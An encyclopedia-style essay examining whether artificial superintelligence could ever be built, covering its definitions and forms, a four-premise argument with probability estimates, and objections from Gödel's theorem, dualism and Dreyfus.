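# Whether artificial superintelligence could ever be built, and what denying it assumes

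## What the claim says and what it leaves open

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical machine, or system of machines, that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of intellectual work, from mathematics and engineering to persuasion and running companies. A machine that outdoes people in only one field, such as a chess program that beats every grandmaster, does not qualify. Human-level AI is less capable than superintelligence and does nearly all intellectual tasks as well as people do.

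Most public argument about superintelligence is about when it will arrive and what it will do. That argument rests on a more limited claim, that there is a reasonable possibility people will someday build it. Someone can accept this claim and still think that superintelligence is two centuries away, that today's methods won't come close to producing it, and that building it would be a disaster.

### Definitions

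The statistician I. J. Good described the idea before the word "superintelligence" was adopted for it. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The usual modern definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) uses the word for systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It calls for a prohibition on building them until scientists broadly agree that the work is safe and until the public supports it.

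These wordings agree in outline but set different thresholds. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's press release, requires only that a machine outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, and names no margin. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggests a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A machine could meet Hardin's wording and fall far short of Chalmers's, so it matters which of them a sceptic has in mind. Good's, Bostrom's and the statement's wordings fall between these two, and "greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of intellectual work" fairly summarises what those three share.

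The word "nearly" is there because some tasks leave no room for improvement. For example, nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses. In *Superintelligent*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) covers such cases by requiring a superintelligence to be either far better than all humans in a domain or optimal there, meaning that no better performance is possible.

The research project AI Impacts (2022) points out that no single brain performs at "human level" if that means matching the most proficient person at every task, because the best surgeon and the best composer are different people. A machine that matched but did not surpass the best human in each field would therefore have a breadth of ability that no individual has.

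None of these definitions requires consciousness. Bostrom leaves open what a superintelligence would consist of and whether it would have experiences. For his argument, Chalmers measures intelligence only by behaviour, because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Believing that no machine could ever really understand anything does not settle whether a machine could outperform people.

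### Three ways of being superintelligent

Bostrom distinguishes three forms, and they are different enough that an objection to one can leave the others alone.

A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. Bostrom's example is an emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular human brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times the speed of the original brain, it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

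A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre appears once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 alive at once.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. People have no experience of anything smarter than the smartest humans, so Bostrom compares humans with less intelligent animals. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours, and trained chimpanzees get years of human instruction, yet none of them reasons abstractly or makes long-term plans as people do. Something in the architecture of the human brain accounts for the difference, and a quality superintelligence would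 surpass humans roughly as much as humans surpass those animals.

A good objection to the collective form appears in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. One commenter observed that Europe in 1700 had a small fraction of today's intellectuals and still had Newton, while today's much larger scientific world doesn't have a thousand times as many Newtons. On this view, organisation limits progress and headcount hardly matters. Others replied that earlier scientists had simply made the easy discoveries. If the commenter is right, MegaEarth would gain far less from its large population than one might expect, but a single mind running ten thousand times faster would avoid the problem because it doesn't have to coordinate with others. The reply about easy discoveries applies to both, since a fast mind would also run out of easy problems.

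Bostrom adds that each of the three forms could, over time, develop the technology to create the other two. Someone who denies that superintelligence is possible therefore has to rule out all three. An argument that no machine could have insights of a higher kind than Einstein's, for instance, doesn't rule out a machine that has Einstein's kind of insight and can do a thousand years of thinking in a day.

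### Possible, feasible, someday, soon

People use "superintelligence is possible" for at least four claims:

- *Physically possible*: the laws of nature do not rule it out.
- *Feasible*: it is physically possible, and it also lies within reach of human skill and resources, given enough time.
- *Someday*: people will in fact build it.
- *Soon*: people will build it within a decade or two, or with the methods they have now.

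Each claim in the list entails those above it. If people build a superintelligence by 2035, then they build one someday. If they build one someday, it was within their reach, and if it was within their reach, it was physically possible. No claim entails those below it, and each step down the list can fail for a different reason.

Whether artificial superintelligence is physically possible depends partly on what minds are. Physicalism is the view that minds are entirely the product of physical processes. Chalmers gives the ordinary biological case for regarding the brain as a machine, meaning a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. Every other organ appears to be such a machine, and the brain seems to be no exception. Someone who thinks an immaterial soul does part of the thinking rejects physicalism, and so has a reason to doubt that any assembly of parts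 could do the same thinking.

Physicalism does not by itself show that a computer could think as well as a person, because computation is a narrower notion than physical process. A computation transforms symbols step by step, following fixed rules that a clerk could apply without understanding them, as in long division. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no such procedure captures. Chalmers notes that this would count against digital computers but not against machines in general, because engineers might build a device that uses the same processes.

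Something can be physically possible even if no one can ever make it. AI Impacts uses the example of Niagara Falls. The exact arrangement of its water over the last ten minutes is possible, since it just occurred, but people may never be able to reproduce it on purpose. Nobody could specify the positions of all that water, and the slightest error would grow until the copy no longer resembled the original.

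Its other example comes from cryptography. A hash function turns any file into a short code of fixed length almost instantly. If the function is well designed, finding a file that produces a given code takes blind trial and error, and each binary digit added to the code doubles the expected number of trials. With 256 digits, the number is around 10<sup>77</sup>. Computer scientists call such a problem intractable, meaning that it can be solved in principle but the resources required become unattainable as the problem grows. AI Impacts sees no sign that creating superhuman AI is a problem of either sort. That judgement could be wrong, and a critic who thinks it is accepts that physics allows superhuman AI but denies that building it is feasible.

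Superintelligence could be feasible and still never be built, because of what Chalmers calls defeaters, which keep intelligent beings from using a capacity they have. He lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war might set technology back enormously. Humanity might also decide not to build something it could build (abstention). Someone who expects abstention can consistently think the engineering is easy.

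Most of the familiar evidence bears on whether superintelligence could be built soon, rather than whether it could ever be built. Suppose a critic shows that language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, fail at some kind of reasoning and that larger ones will fail as well. That would be a case against one method, and perhaps against an early date. To argue that superintelligence could never be built, the critic would also have to show that no other method will ever do better, which evidence about language models cannot establish.

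People can reject artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a goal and still pursue something close to superintelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of current approaches, attack the term "AGI", which people use in many senses, often for something like human-level AI. They think that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way, that a system good at literally everything is infeasible, and that the field should focus on specialised systems and on "world models", internal models of how the world behaves that a system can plan with. In place of AGI, they propose AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and that fills in skills humans lack. A collection of such specialists would come close to superintelligence as Bostrom defines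 it.

### A worked example

A person might give a 5% chance that someone builds a superintelligence by 2035 and an 85% chance that someone eventually does. These estimates are consistent because the 85% includes the 5%. The other 80 percentage points are the chance that it happens after 2035, and the remaining 15% is the chance that it never happens.

She disagrees with someone who expects superintelligence soon, who might put the chance at 70% by 2035 and 90% ever, and with a denier, who might say 1% and 2%. The numbers are invented, but they can be used to work out what each of the three should think if 2035 passes without superintelligence. Each person's new probability that it will ever be built is the probability they had placed on later dates, divided by the probability they had given to 2035 passing without it. Hers is 0.80 divided by 0.95, or 84%.

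| | Chance by 2035 | Chance ever | Chance ever, once 2035 has passed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster of imminence | 70% | 90% | 67% |
| Person in the example | 5% | 85% | 84% |
| Denier | 1% | 2% | 1% |

When the year passes without superintelligence, the forecaster's confidence that it will ever be built falls by 23 points, and hers falls by about one. Evidence against "soon" therefore has some bearing on "someday", in proportion to how much probability a person had placed on an early date. The table also shows why arguments about timelines settle little here. She and the denier are 83 points apart on whether superintelligence will ever exist, but they nearly agree about 2035, so a bet on that date would hardly distinguish them.

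Chalmers and Bostrom have both held views like this. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. Bostrom (2009) wrote in a short essay, *Superintelligence*, that human-level AI did not seem imminent, and that people should give some real weight to the possibilities that it would take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries. In the preface to his later book of the same title, he says that no part of his argument depends on a breakthrough being near.

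### What "reasonable possibility" asks for

The limited claim can be true at a probability well below 85%. A reasonable possibility is a probability too large to ignore, and how large that is depends on the stakes. Families, for example, insure their houses even though they don't expect a fire. Chalmers applies this reasoning to an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. He argues that it would be among the most important events in the planet's history, so even a small chance of it is worth thinking about in advance.

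No exact threshold follows from this. For an event of that size, a one in a hundred chance surely counts as a reasonable possibility, one in a billion probably does not, and people may reasonably differ about the odds in between. Because the bar is so low, someone can doubt that superintelligence will be built, or think that nobody knows, without disagreeing with the claim. To deny it, a person has to be close to certain that something will keep people from building a superintelligence for as long as humanity lasts.

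### Whether a claim with no deadline is empty

A forecast that names a date can be proved wrong when the date passes. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky expected the intelligence explosion by 2021. Chalmers, who collected these forecasts, notes that Yudkowsky later marked his article "obsolete". A working machine would prove the claim that superintelligence could someday be built, but because the claim sets no deadline, no number of years without one would disprove it.

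The claim sets no date, which appears to make it easier to defend. If the chance of success is only 0.5% each year, the chance of at least one success within three centuries is 78%. Critics therefore complain that the claim is empty, because it looks safe whatever happens and so must contain little information about the world.

A claim about the future can be refuted without waiting to see whether it comes true. "Someone will someday build a perpetual motion machine" has no deadline, yet physicists reject it because it conflicts with the conservation of energy. The claim that superintelligence is possible could be refuted in the same way, by proving that thought needs an ingredient no artefact can have, by showing that the best possible performance on nearly every task is close to what people already achieve, or by proving that the construction problem is intractable. Philosophers and scientists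 have argued for versions of all three.

The 78% also overstates how much time helps, because it assumes that superintelligence is feasible and has a half-percent chance of being built each year. If it is infeasible, the chance is zero however long we wait. Someone who thinks these two cases are equally likely should put the chance at 39% over the next three centuries, and at no more than 50% even with unlimited time. A longer horizon reduces doubts about delay but not doubts about feasibility, which are the ones a serious denier has.

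A defender could still make the claim empty by wording it carelessly. "Superintelligence will come unless something prevents it" is close to a tautology if "something" can mean any obstacle. To avoid this, Chalmers restricts his defeaters to things that stop people, or machines, from exercising an ability they really have. A discovery that nobody could ever have had the ability would therefore count against his claim. He also adds a loose deadline, "within centuries", which a defender can easily adopt if having no time limit seems too generous.

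The complaint is partly right, because the bare claim that people may someday build a superintelligence is of little help to a legislature deciding on this year's bills. The claim is equally true whether the machine is five years away or five hundred. Anyone who wants to use it to guide action soon has to add evidence about dates and defend that evidence too. A writer who defends only "someday" when questioned, then goes back to planning for 2030, is relying on a claim they haven't defended. Critics also confuse the two claims when they refute a forecast for 2030 and conclude that nobody will ever build the machine.

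## The argument that superintelligence can be built

The case that people may someday build a superintelligence comes down to four premises:

1. A machine could do what a human mind does.
2. The human level is not the highest possible.
3. People could build a machine above the human level.
4. They will not stop first.

Together, the first two premises imply that superintelligence is physically possible. The third adds that building it is feasible, and the fourth that it could someday be built. For the conclusion to be about superintelligence, "above" has to mean far above in nearly all kinds of intellectual work. A machine slightly better than the best mathematician would satisfy a weak reading of the third premise but leave the conclusion unproved.

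### Four versions of the argument

The mathematician Alan Turing (1951) gave an early version of the argument in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk for BBC radio. He started from what he called the universality of digital computers. One computer can stand in for any other machine that takes in data and later prints results, because a programmer can have it calculate what the other machine would print. If the brain is a machine of this kind, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain.

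Turing said that people could reasonably challenge several of his assumptions. He assumed that the brain's behaviour could be predicted by calculation, at least in principle, but the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy rules this out. He also assumed that the computer would have enough speed and storage, and guessed that it would have to be at least a hundred times as large as the one then running at Manchester. A more complicated brain would need a larger computer and a more complicated programme, but not a different computer design.

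Turing thought the best criticism was that nobody knew how to write a programme that would make a machine think, and he agreed with it. He compared the task to writing a treatise on family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island, without enough paper and without knowing what to write. He still believed that someone would find the programme. He said much less about the other premises, but remarked that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, and that this danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

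Chalmers builds the case in three steps. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at a far higher level, which he compares to a human's lead over a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, complained in an article for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Chalmers refused to define these terms, but Chalmers's 2010 paper defines all three.

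For the first step, Chalmers argues that a brain could be emulated and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second step depends on what he calls an extendible method, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't make the children more intelligent. Emulation has a similar limit, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no smarter. Programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, however, so Chalmers expects that a human-level machine made in one of these ways would soon be followed by a more intelligent one. If emulation came first, he thinks it would help people find an extendible method.

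The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. In a reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers answered that getting from the human level to just above it needs only a small extension. His argument for getting from there to AI++ relies on a separate assumption, that a more intelligent designer can design a proportionately more intelligent machine. He calls this the most crucial assumption of the third step and the most promising place for an opponent to resist. The limited claim requires less, since a machine could greatly exceed the best humans and still fall well short of AI++.

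Chalmers qualifies every step with "absent defeaters", so he argues for the first three premises and leaves the fourth open. Of the defeaters he lists, he thinks disinclination and active prevention are the most likely to stop the process.

The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris gave a popular version of the argument in his talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016). He said that anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible must find fault with one of three assumptions: that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, that people will continue to improve their machines, and that people are probably nowhere near the peak of intelligence. Harris added that the rate of progress doesn't matter, because any progress will eventually lead to superintelligence.

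That inference holds only if the gains don't shrink too quickly. If each decade's gain is half the size of the one before, machines improve forever, but their total improvement never reaches twice the first decade's gain, which may leave them below the human level. Harris doesn't argue for this part of the third premise, and his phrasing makes it easy to miss. He says that people will go on improving their technology "if we are at all able to", but a critic of the third premise disputes that they are able to.

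AI Impacts gives the longest version of the argument, in ten steps. The first four are meant to show that superhuman AI is physically possible, the next three that people could make it, and the last three that they will. AI Impacts points out that brains evolved under limits on energy and head size that machines don't share, and lists hardware advantages such as speed, which *If Anyone Builds It*'s online supplement *How smart could a superintelligence get?* also cites. On the fourth premise, it argues that superhuman AI would be worth at least as much as the global labour market, and that its creators could probably keep a good part of that value, as makers of commercial software do. It calls this step "relatively uncertain" because social or legal penalties might cancel the incentive. Its conclusion is also weaker than the claim that superintelligence can be built, because "superhuman AI"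 here means a set of systems that match people at virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them at some, whereas a superintelligence has to surpass them at nearly all.

| Premise | Chalmers | Harris | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A machine could do what a human mind does | The brain is a machine, and evolution produced it | Intelligence is information processing in physical systems | Human brains exist |
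| 2. The human level is not the highest possible | Human thought is unlikely to be near the physical limits | People are probably nowhere near the peak | Nobody knows of a reason to put brains near the limit |
| 3. People could build a machine above it | Extendible methods, then machines that design better machines | Assumed | Nothing evident makes the task intractable, and AI already does many human tasks |
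| 4. They will not stop first | Set aside ("absent defeaters") | Intelligence is too valuable to stop improving | Large but uncertain incentives |

People who disagree about the dangers of AI can agree on much of this argument. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, who thinks warnings about AI are misplaced, accepts the main idea behind the first premise. He regards the brain as only the best-known example of a system that gets its intelligence from processing information and controlling what it does.

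### What the existence of brains proves

Chalmers, Harris and AI Impacts all use some form of the existence-proof argument. Brains are intelligent and they are physical objects, so people can build an intelligent physical object. The first two claims establish that human intelligence is physically possible, at least for a physicalist. The conclusion goes further because it is about what people can build, including from materials other than living tissue.

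Even the claim of physical possibility has to be stated carefully. If a brain has room for the knowledge of only one career, a machine that could do every career would need to store far more than a brain does, and might cost far more to run. A single brain would then not be evidence that such a machine is possible at the price of one person's labour. AI Impacts therefore uses the whole human population as its example, since it includes someone good at each job. An employer who needs one task done pays only for that person's work.

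A sceptic can accept all of this and reply that a thing's existence doesn't prove it could have come about in any other way. Every brain so far has grown inside an animal. That doesn't prove that anyone could grow one in a vat, and it proves even less about a computer running a program. Computers can't even predict a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) for very long, because tiny errors in the starting position grow until the simulated pendulum moves quite differently from the real one.

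The sceptic is right as a point of logic. AI Impacts concedes something similar when it notes that people already create brains by having children, and that this doesn't straightforwardly show they could create a different system with the same intelligence. In the first version of its argument, the heading of the opening part is a claim about what is "physically possible". *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), a wiki version that AI Impacts published two days later, uses the phrase "physically feasible at some point in time", which is the stronger claim and the one the argument needs.

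AI Impacts considers why something that exists might be impossible to make to order, such as the last ten minutes of Niagara Falls or a file that matches a given hash. It finds two natural reasons. People may be unable to turn a description of what they want into instructions for making it, or they may be unable to carry out those instructions precisely enough. AI Impacts thinks superhuman intelligence raises neither problem, but gives little argument for this view.

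The case that superintelligence can be built is fairly good where precision is concerned, because an intelligent machine has to think well but doesn't have to match a particular person thought for thought. Chalmers asks of an emulation only that it replicate "approximate patterns of behavior". Niagara is hard to reproduce because only one exact arrangement of water will do, but countless arrangements would make a waterfall. Similarly, a simulated double pendulum drifts away from the real one but still swings as double pendulums do. Intelligence also doesn't seem to require one exact arrangement of the brain, since no two people have identical wiring, and most brains keep working through tiredness, ageing and minor injury.

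The hash function is a more troubling comparison. Engineers could use the description "a machine that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work" to recognise success, but not to work out how to achieve it, just as a hash lets anyone check a candidate file but doesn't help them find one. Turing's treatise on Mars raises the same worry.

A near miss can help in the search for a more capable program, but not in the search for a file with a given hash. A file whose hash matches half the target's digits is no closer to the right file, so it gives no guidance for the next guess. A program that translates slightly better than the last one is usually a good starting point for the next attempt, and researchers can keep what worked and change the rest. They may not even need to understand why it worked. Turing compared giving a machine its orders to planting a seed, which grows whether or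 not the gardener understands how.

AI Impacts adds that existing methods already produce systems that recognise images and write human-like language. It argues that it would be somewhat surprising if doing these tasks at the human level required methods so different that nobody could find them. It treats this as weak support, which seems right, because systems could come close to the human level without showing that the methods needed to reach it can be found.

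None of this shows that the machine could be a computer. Turing's universality result shows that it could, but only if a computer can calculate the processes behind human thought, which Penrose denies.

Some critics also say that the existence-proof argument proves too much. If human intelligence shows that runaway machine intelligence is possible, they argue, people should be just as worried that someone could use notes and drugs to become ever more intelligent and take over the universe. Nobody worries about this, because everyone assumes that machines would differ from brains in ways that matter. But the larger those differences are, the less evidence brains provide about what machines could do.

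A defender can answer that brains and computers are evidence for different premises. Brains support the first premise. Software supports the third, because engineers can easily copy, edit and speed it up, whereas rearranging a person's neurons would take surgery. The criticism still has some force, because a superintelligence would need both the range of a human mind and the flexibility of a program, and finding these in separate systems doesn't prove that one machine could have both.

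The second premise has no existence proof, since nobody has encountered a mind far above the human level. Support for it has to come from theory and from the particular tasks at which machines already beat people.

### Betting against human ingenuity

Defenders of the argument sometimes accuse deniers of underestimating people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell does so in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (October 2019), responding to an expert panel's remark that superhuman robots are probably not even possible. He says the panel gave no arguments or evidence, and compares its remark to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He argues that people can't protect themselves from a catastrophe by "betting against human ingenuity".

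The charge of pessimism fits someone who accepts that the laws of physics allow superintelligence but assumes that engineers will never manage it. It fits other deniers badly. For centuries, people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that it can't be done. A mathematician who says nobody will ever do it isn't pessimistic about geometers. Someone who rejects the first premise because they think minds are partly non-physical, or the second because they think performance on most tasks has a low ceiling, is making the same kind of claim, though without Lindemann's proof. Someone who rejects the fourth premise because they expect people to choose not to build superintelligence may think highly of both people's engineering and their judgement.

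Russell also asks what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. A proof can exist for a single task, as it does for noughts and crosses, but one covering nearly all intellectual work would be far harder to find. His question is therefore a serious difficulty for anyone who rejects the second premise. It is less serious for someone who rejects the third, because that person can cite the history of AI. Chalmers conceded in 2010 that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult and that the failure of early forecasts should lower people's confidence.

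The replies to Chalmers show how varied denials can be. He set out his argument in steps partly so that critics would have to say which one they rejected. By his count, about seven of the 26 commentaries were wholeheartedly sceptical, and only three of those engaged with the steps in detail. Three of the others suggested that AI would leave out something crucial to human intelligence: understanding for the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, embodiment for the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, and culture for the psychiatrist Chris Nunn.

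Chalmers replied that his argument doesn't equate intelligence with information processing. He said that the same steps can be run with "understanding" in place of "intelligence", and that engineers could give a machine a body and a society if it needed them. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, a milder sceptic, suggested that people are probably living in a simulation and that its creators will destroy them before they can build a superintelligence. This is a doubt about the fourth premise, not about engineers' ability.

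### How confident a denial has to be

Because the conclusion needs all four premises, a person can work out how likely it is by multiplying. Each figure after the first has to be a conditional probability, which means the chance that a premise is true supposing that the earlier ones are. Take someone with moderate doubts throughout, who gives the premises 80%, 80%, 70% and 70%:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.31

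She should put the chance that people will ever build a superintelligence at about 31%, which is below half but far too high to ignore. If she leaves out the fourth premise, the chance that superintelligence is feasible is about 45%.

A denier must be much more confident to bring the conclusion's probability down to 1%. If he doubts all four premises equally, he must put each at about 32%, since 0.32⁴ ≈ 0.01. Putting each at 50% would still leave the conclusion at about 6%. He could instead reject only one premise and keep her figures for the other three.

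| How the denier reaches 1% | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Premise 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts all four equally | 32% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Rejects only the first | 2.6% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Rejects only the second | 80% | 2.6% | 70% | 70% |
| Rejects only the third | 80% | 80% | 2.2% | 70% |
| Rejects only the fourth | 80% | 80% | 70% | 2.2% |

So he must either think that every premise is about twice as likely to be false as true, or be more than 97% sure that a particular one is false. Neither position is absurd, and a proof that the second premise is false would justify the latter. But a list of reasons for doubt that each lower a premise from 90% to 70% is far too weak to justify either.

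The same arithmetic applies to overconfident defenders of the argument. Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, reports that anyone who accepts Harris's three assumptions should recognise that superintelligence is inevitable. But someone who is 90% sure of each assumption, given the ones before it, should be only about 73% sure that all three are true.

Someone might also arrive at a low probability of superintelligence without saying which premise is false. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the fact that we find ourselves to be human. He proposes that people should reason as if they were a random sample from all moments of experience, weighted towards larger minds. If vast artificial minds will exist, they have most of the weight, so it would be surprising to find oneself human.

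Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person initially gives superintelligence a 50% chance, and that human minds have a thousandth of the total weight if superintelligence is coming and nearly all the weight otherwise. Finding herself human should then lower her estimate to about 0.1%. This result depends entirely on the sampling principle, and philosophers dispute such principles. A rival, the self-indication assumption, gives extra probability to theories on which there are more observers. If it weights minds by size in the same way, it raises the odds of superintelligence a thousandfold, which returns her estimate to about 50%.

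Multiplying the probabilities of premises also has problems. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses a chain of premises to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, but he warns that the estimate may depend too much on the number of premises. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so each extra step tends to lower the total. If each step is given 80%, a three-step argument comes out at 51%, a four-step argument at 41%, and a ten-step argument at 11%. Multiplying through AI Impacts' ten steps in this way would also be a mistake because several of them only summarize earlier steps.

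Carlsmith notes that a short argument carries the opposite risk, since it can hide how many things have to be true. Harris's version is an example, because the third premise is left implicit in the assumption that people will keep going.

Another mistake is to forget that the later probabilities are conditional on the earlier premises. To estimate the third, a person has to assume that minds are mechanical and that much greater intelligence is possible, and then ask how likely it is that people could build it. Someone who lowers this estimate because they doubt that minds are mechanical has counted that doubt twice.

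The several-routes objection is that multiplying the premises' probabilities gives only a lower bound when the conclusion could come true without all of them. Carlsmith says this about his own estimates, because catastrophes could happen in ways that his premises leave out. The objection applies less directly here, because a superintelligence could hardly exist if no machine could do what a human mind does, if nothing could be much more capable than people, or if people stopped before building one. The different routes matter mainly within the third premise, since researchers might succeed through brain emulation, machine learning or artificial evolution, and only one of these would have to work.

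Suppose each of these three methods has a 40% chance of working. If their chances are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the probability that at least one works is about 78%. With the other three premises at 80%, 80% and 70%, the conclusion has a probability of about 35%. If instead the methods would all work or all fail together, having three is no better than having one, so the third premise stays at 40% and the conclusion falls to about 18%. The real figure is probably in between, because the methods share only some obstacles. An inability to scan a brain in enough detail would stop only emulation, while a severe shortage of computing power could stop all three.

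## The view that no machine could do what a human mind does

The oldest reason for rejecting the first premise is the belief that thinking is the work of an immaterial soul. Turing answered this objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he proposed judging a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's. As he describes it, God has given a soul to every man and woman but to no animal or machine, so no animal or machine can think.

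Turing rejected this view, but he replied to it in theological terms. He argued that an omnipotent God could give a soul to an elephant, presumably along with a brain good enough for the soul to use, and could do the same for a machine. People who built the machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do when they have children. A believer who still holds that no machine could do what a human mind does must therefore claim to know that God would refuse to give a machine a soul. They must also claim that the mind's work requires a soul, because otherwise a soulless machine might design bridges and win lawsuits without "thinking" in their sense.

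Some nineteenth-century scientists held a secular version of this view, called vitalism, which said that living things contained something no arrangement of lifeless matter could reproduce. The physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that life's influence on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". If Anyone Builds It's *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts* compares present doubts about machine intelligence to Kelvin's. Friedrich Wöhler had already made urea, a product of living bodies, by ordinary chemistry in 1828 (though some historians think this result mattered less than textbooks suggest), and biologists later worked out how muscles contract and how cells copy DNA. Kelvin found life mysterious because he didn't know how bodies worked, and people may find intelligence mysterious because they don't know how it works. This is a good reply to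 someone who doubts machine intelligence only because thought seems too remarkable for machinery, but it doesn't address specific reasons why machines must fail.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that human mathematicians can do something that no computer can, and Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

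They start from a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. A computer that prints only what it can prove corresponds to a formal system, because its program fixes every step. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

For any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F proved G, it could also prove that G is provable, and from that the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore F cannot prove G, and G is true.

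The argument against machines then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some machine can prove exactly what a certain mathematician can prove. Its output corresponds to a formal system, F.
2. F is consistent, because the mathematician is.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its sentence G.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So she can prove something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the first step.

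Since the same reasoning applies to any machine, Lucas concludes that no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

The second and fourth steps are weak. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional as well as the mathematician can. As the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960, she has to know that F is consistent to assert G itself. Nobody knows that people are consistent, even when they reason carefully. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that it led to a contradiction.

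Lucas replied that human inconsistencies resemble a machine's malfunctions. In standard logic, an inconsistent system can prove any statement, whereas people who notice a contradiction withdraw a statement. But engineers could program a machine to withdraw statements too, and then neither the machine nor the person would be guaranteed to be consistent.

People also can't see the truth of every Gödel sentence. A formal system that matched a mathematician's abilities might take billions of lines to write down, and she might be unable to recognise it as a description of herself, let alone check it for contradictions. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that the argument shows at most that if she is a machine, she cannot fully know her own program.

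Penrose tried to close this gap. In a later version of his argument, the mathematician supposes that she is F, relies on her knowledge that her own reasoning is sound, and derives a contradiction. Chalmers answered in 1995 that her claim to know she is sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not she is a machine.

Even if the Gödel argument succeeded, it would show little about what machines can do. A machine that couldn't prove its own Gödel sentence might still beat every mathematician at proving the theorems people care about, and a second machine, with the consistency of the first machine's formal system as an extra axiom, could easily prove that sentence. Turing made a similar point in 1950, that a person might triumph over one machine but not over all machines at once. Penrose uses the argument to support his view that the brain relies on quantum processes no computer could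 simulate, a proposal that has won little support among physicists and neuroscientists.

### Skills that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based his case on ordinary skill. When he published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI, in which programmers write facts and rules for a computer to apply. Dreyfus argued that skilled people do not work from such rules. A learner driver may change gear at a set speed because an instructor said so, but an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine, the slope and the traffic without consulting any rule. If researchers ask her what rules she follows, she will probably list the ones she learned as a beginner.

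Dreyfus argued that adding more rules doesn't help, because every rule has exceptions. A program would need further rules to decide when the first ones apply, and those would have exceptions too. People escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime of practice, which let them see at once what matters in a situation. He concluded that computers, which only follow explicit rules, could never match human intelligence.

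Dreyfus was largely right about symbolic AI, and right that experts cannot state most of what they know. But his conclusion also assumed that a computer can have a skill only if somebody can write the skill down. Systems that learn from examples have refuted this. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, which a training procedure changes little by little until the outputs fit a set of examples. Programmers write the arithmetic and the training procedure, but they write no rules for recognising a face or telling a good position in the game Go from a bad one, and networks can do both. Language models write fluent English although no linguist has produced a complete set of rules for English.

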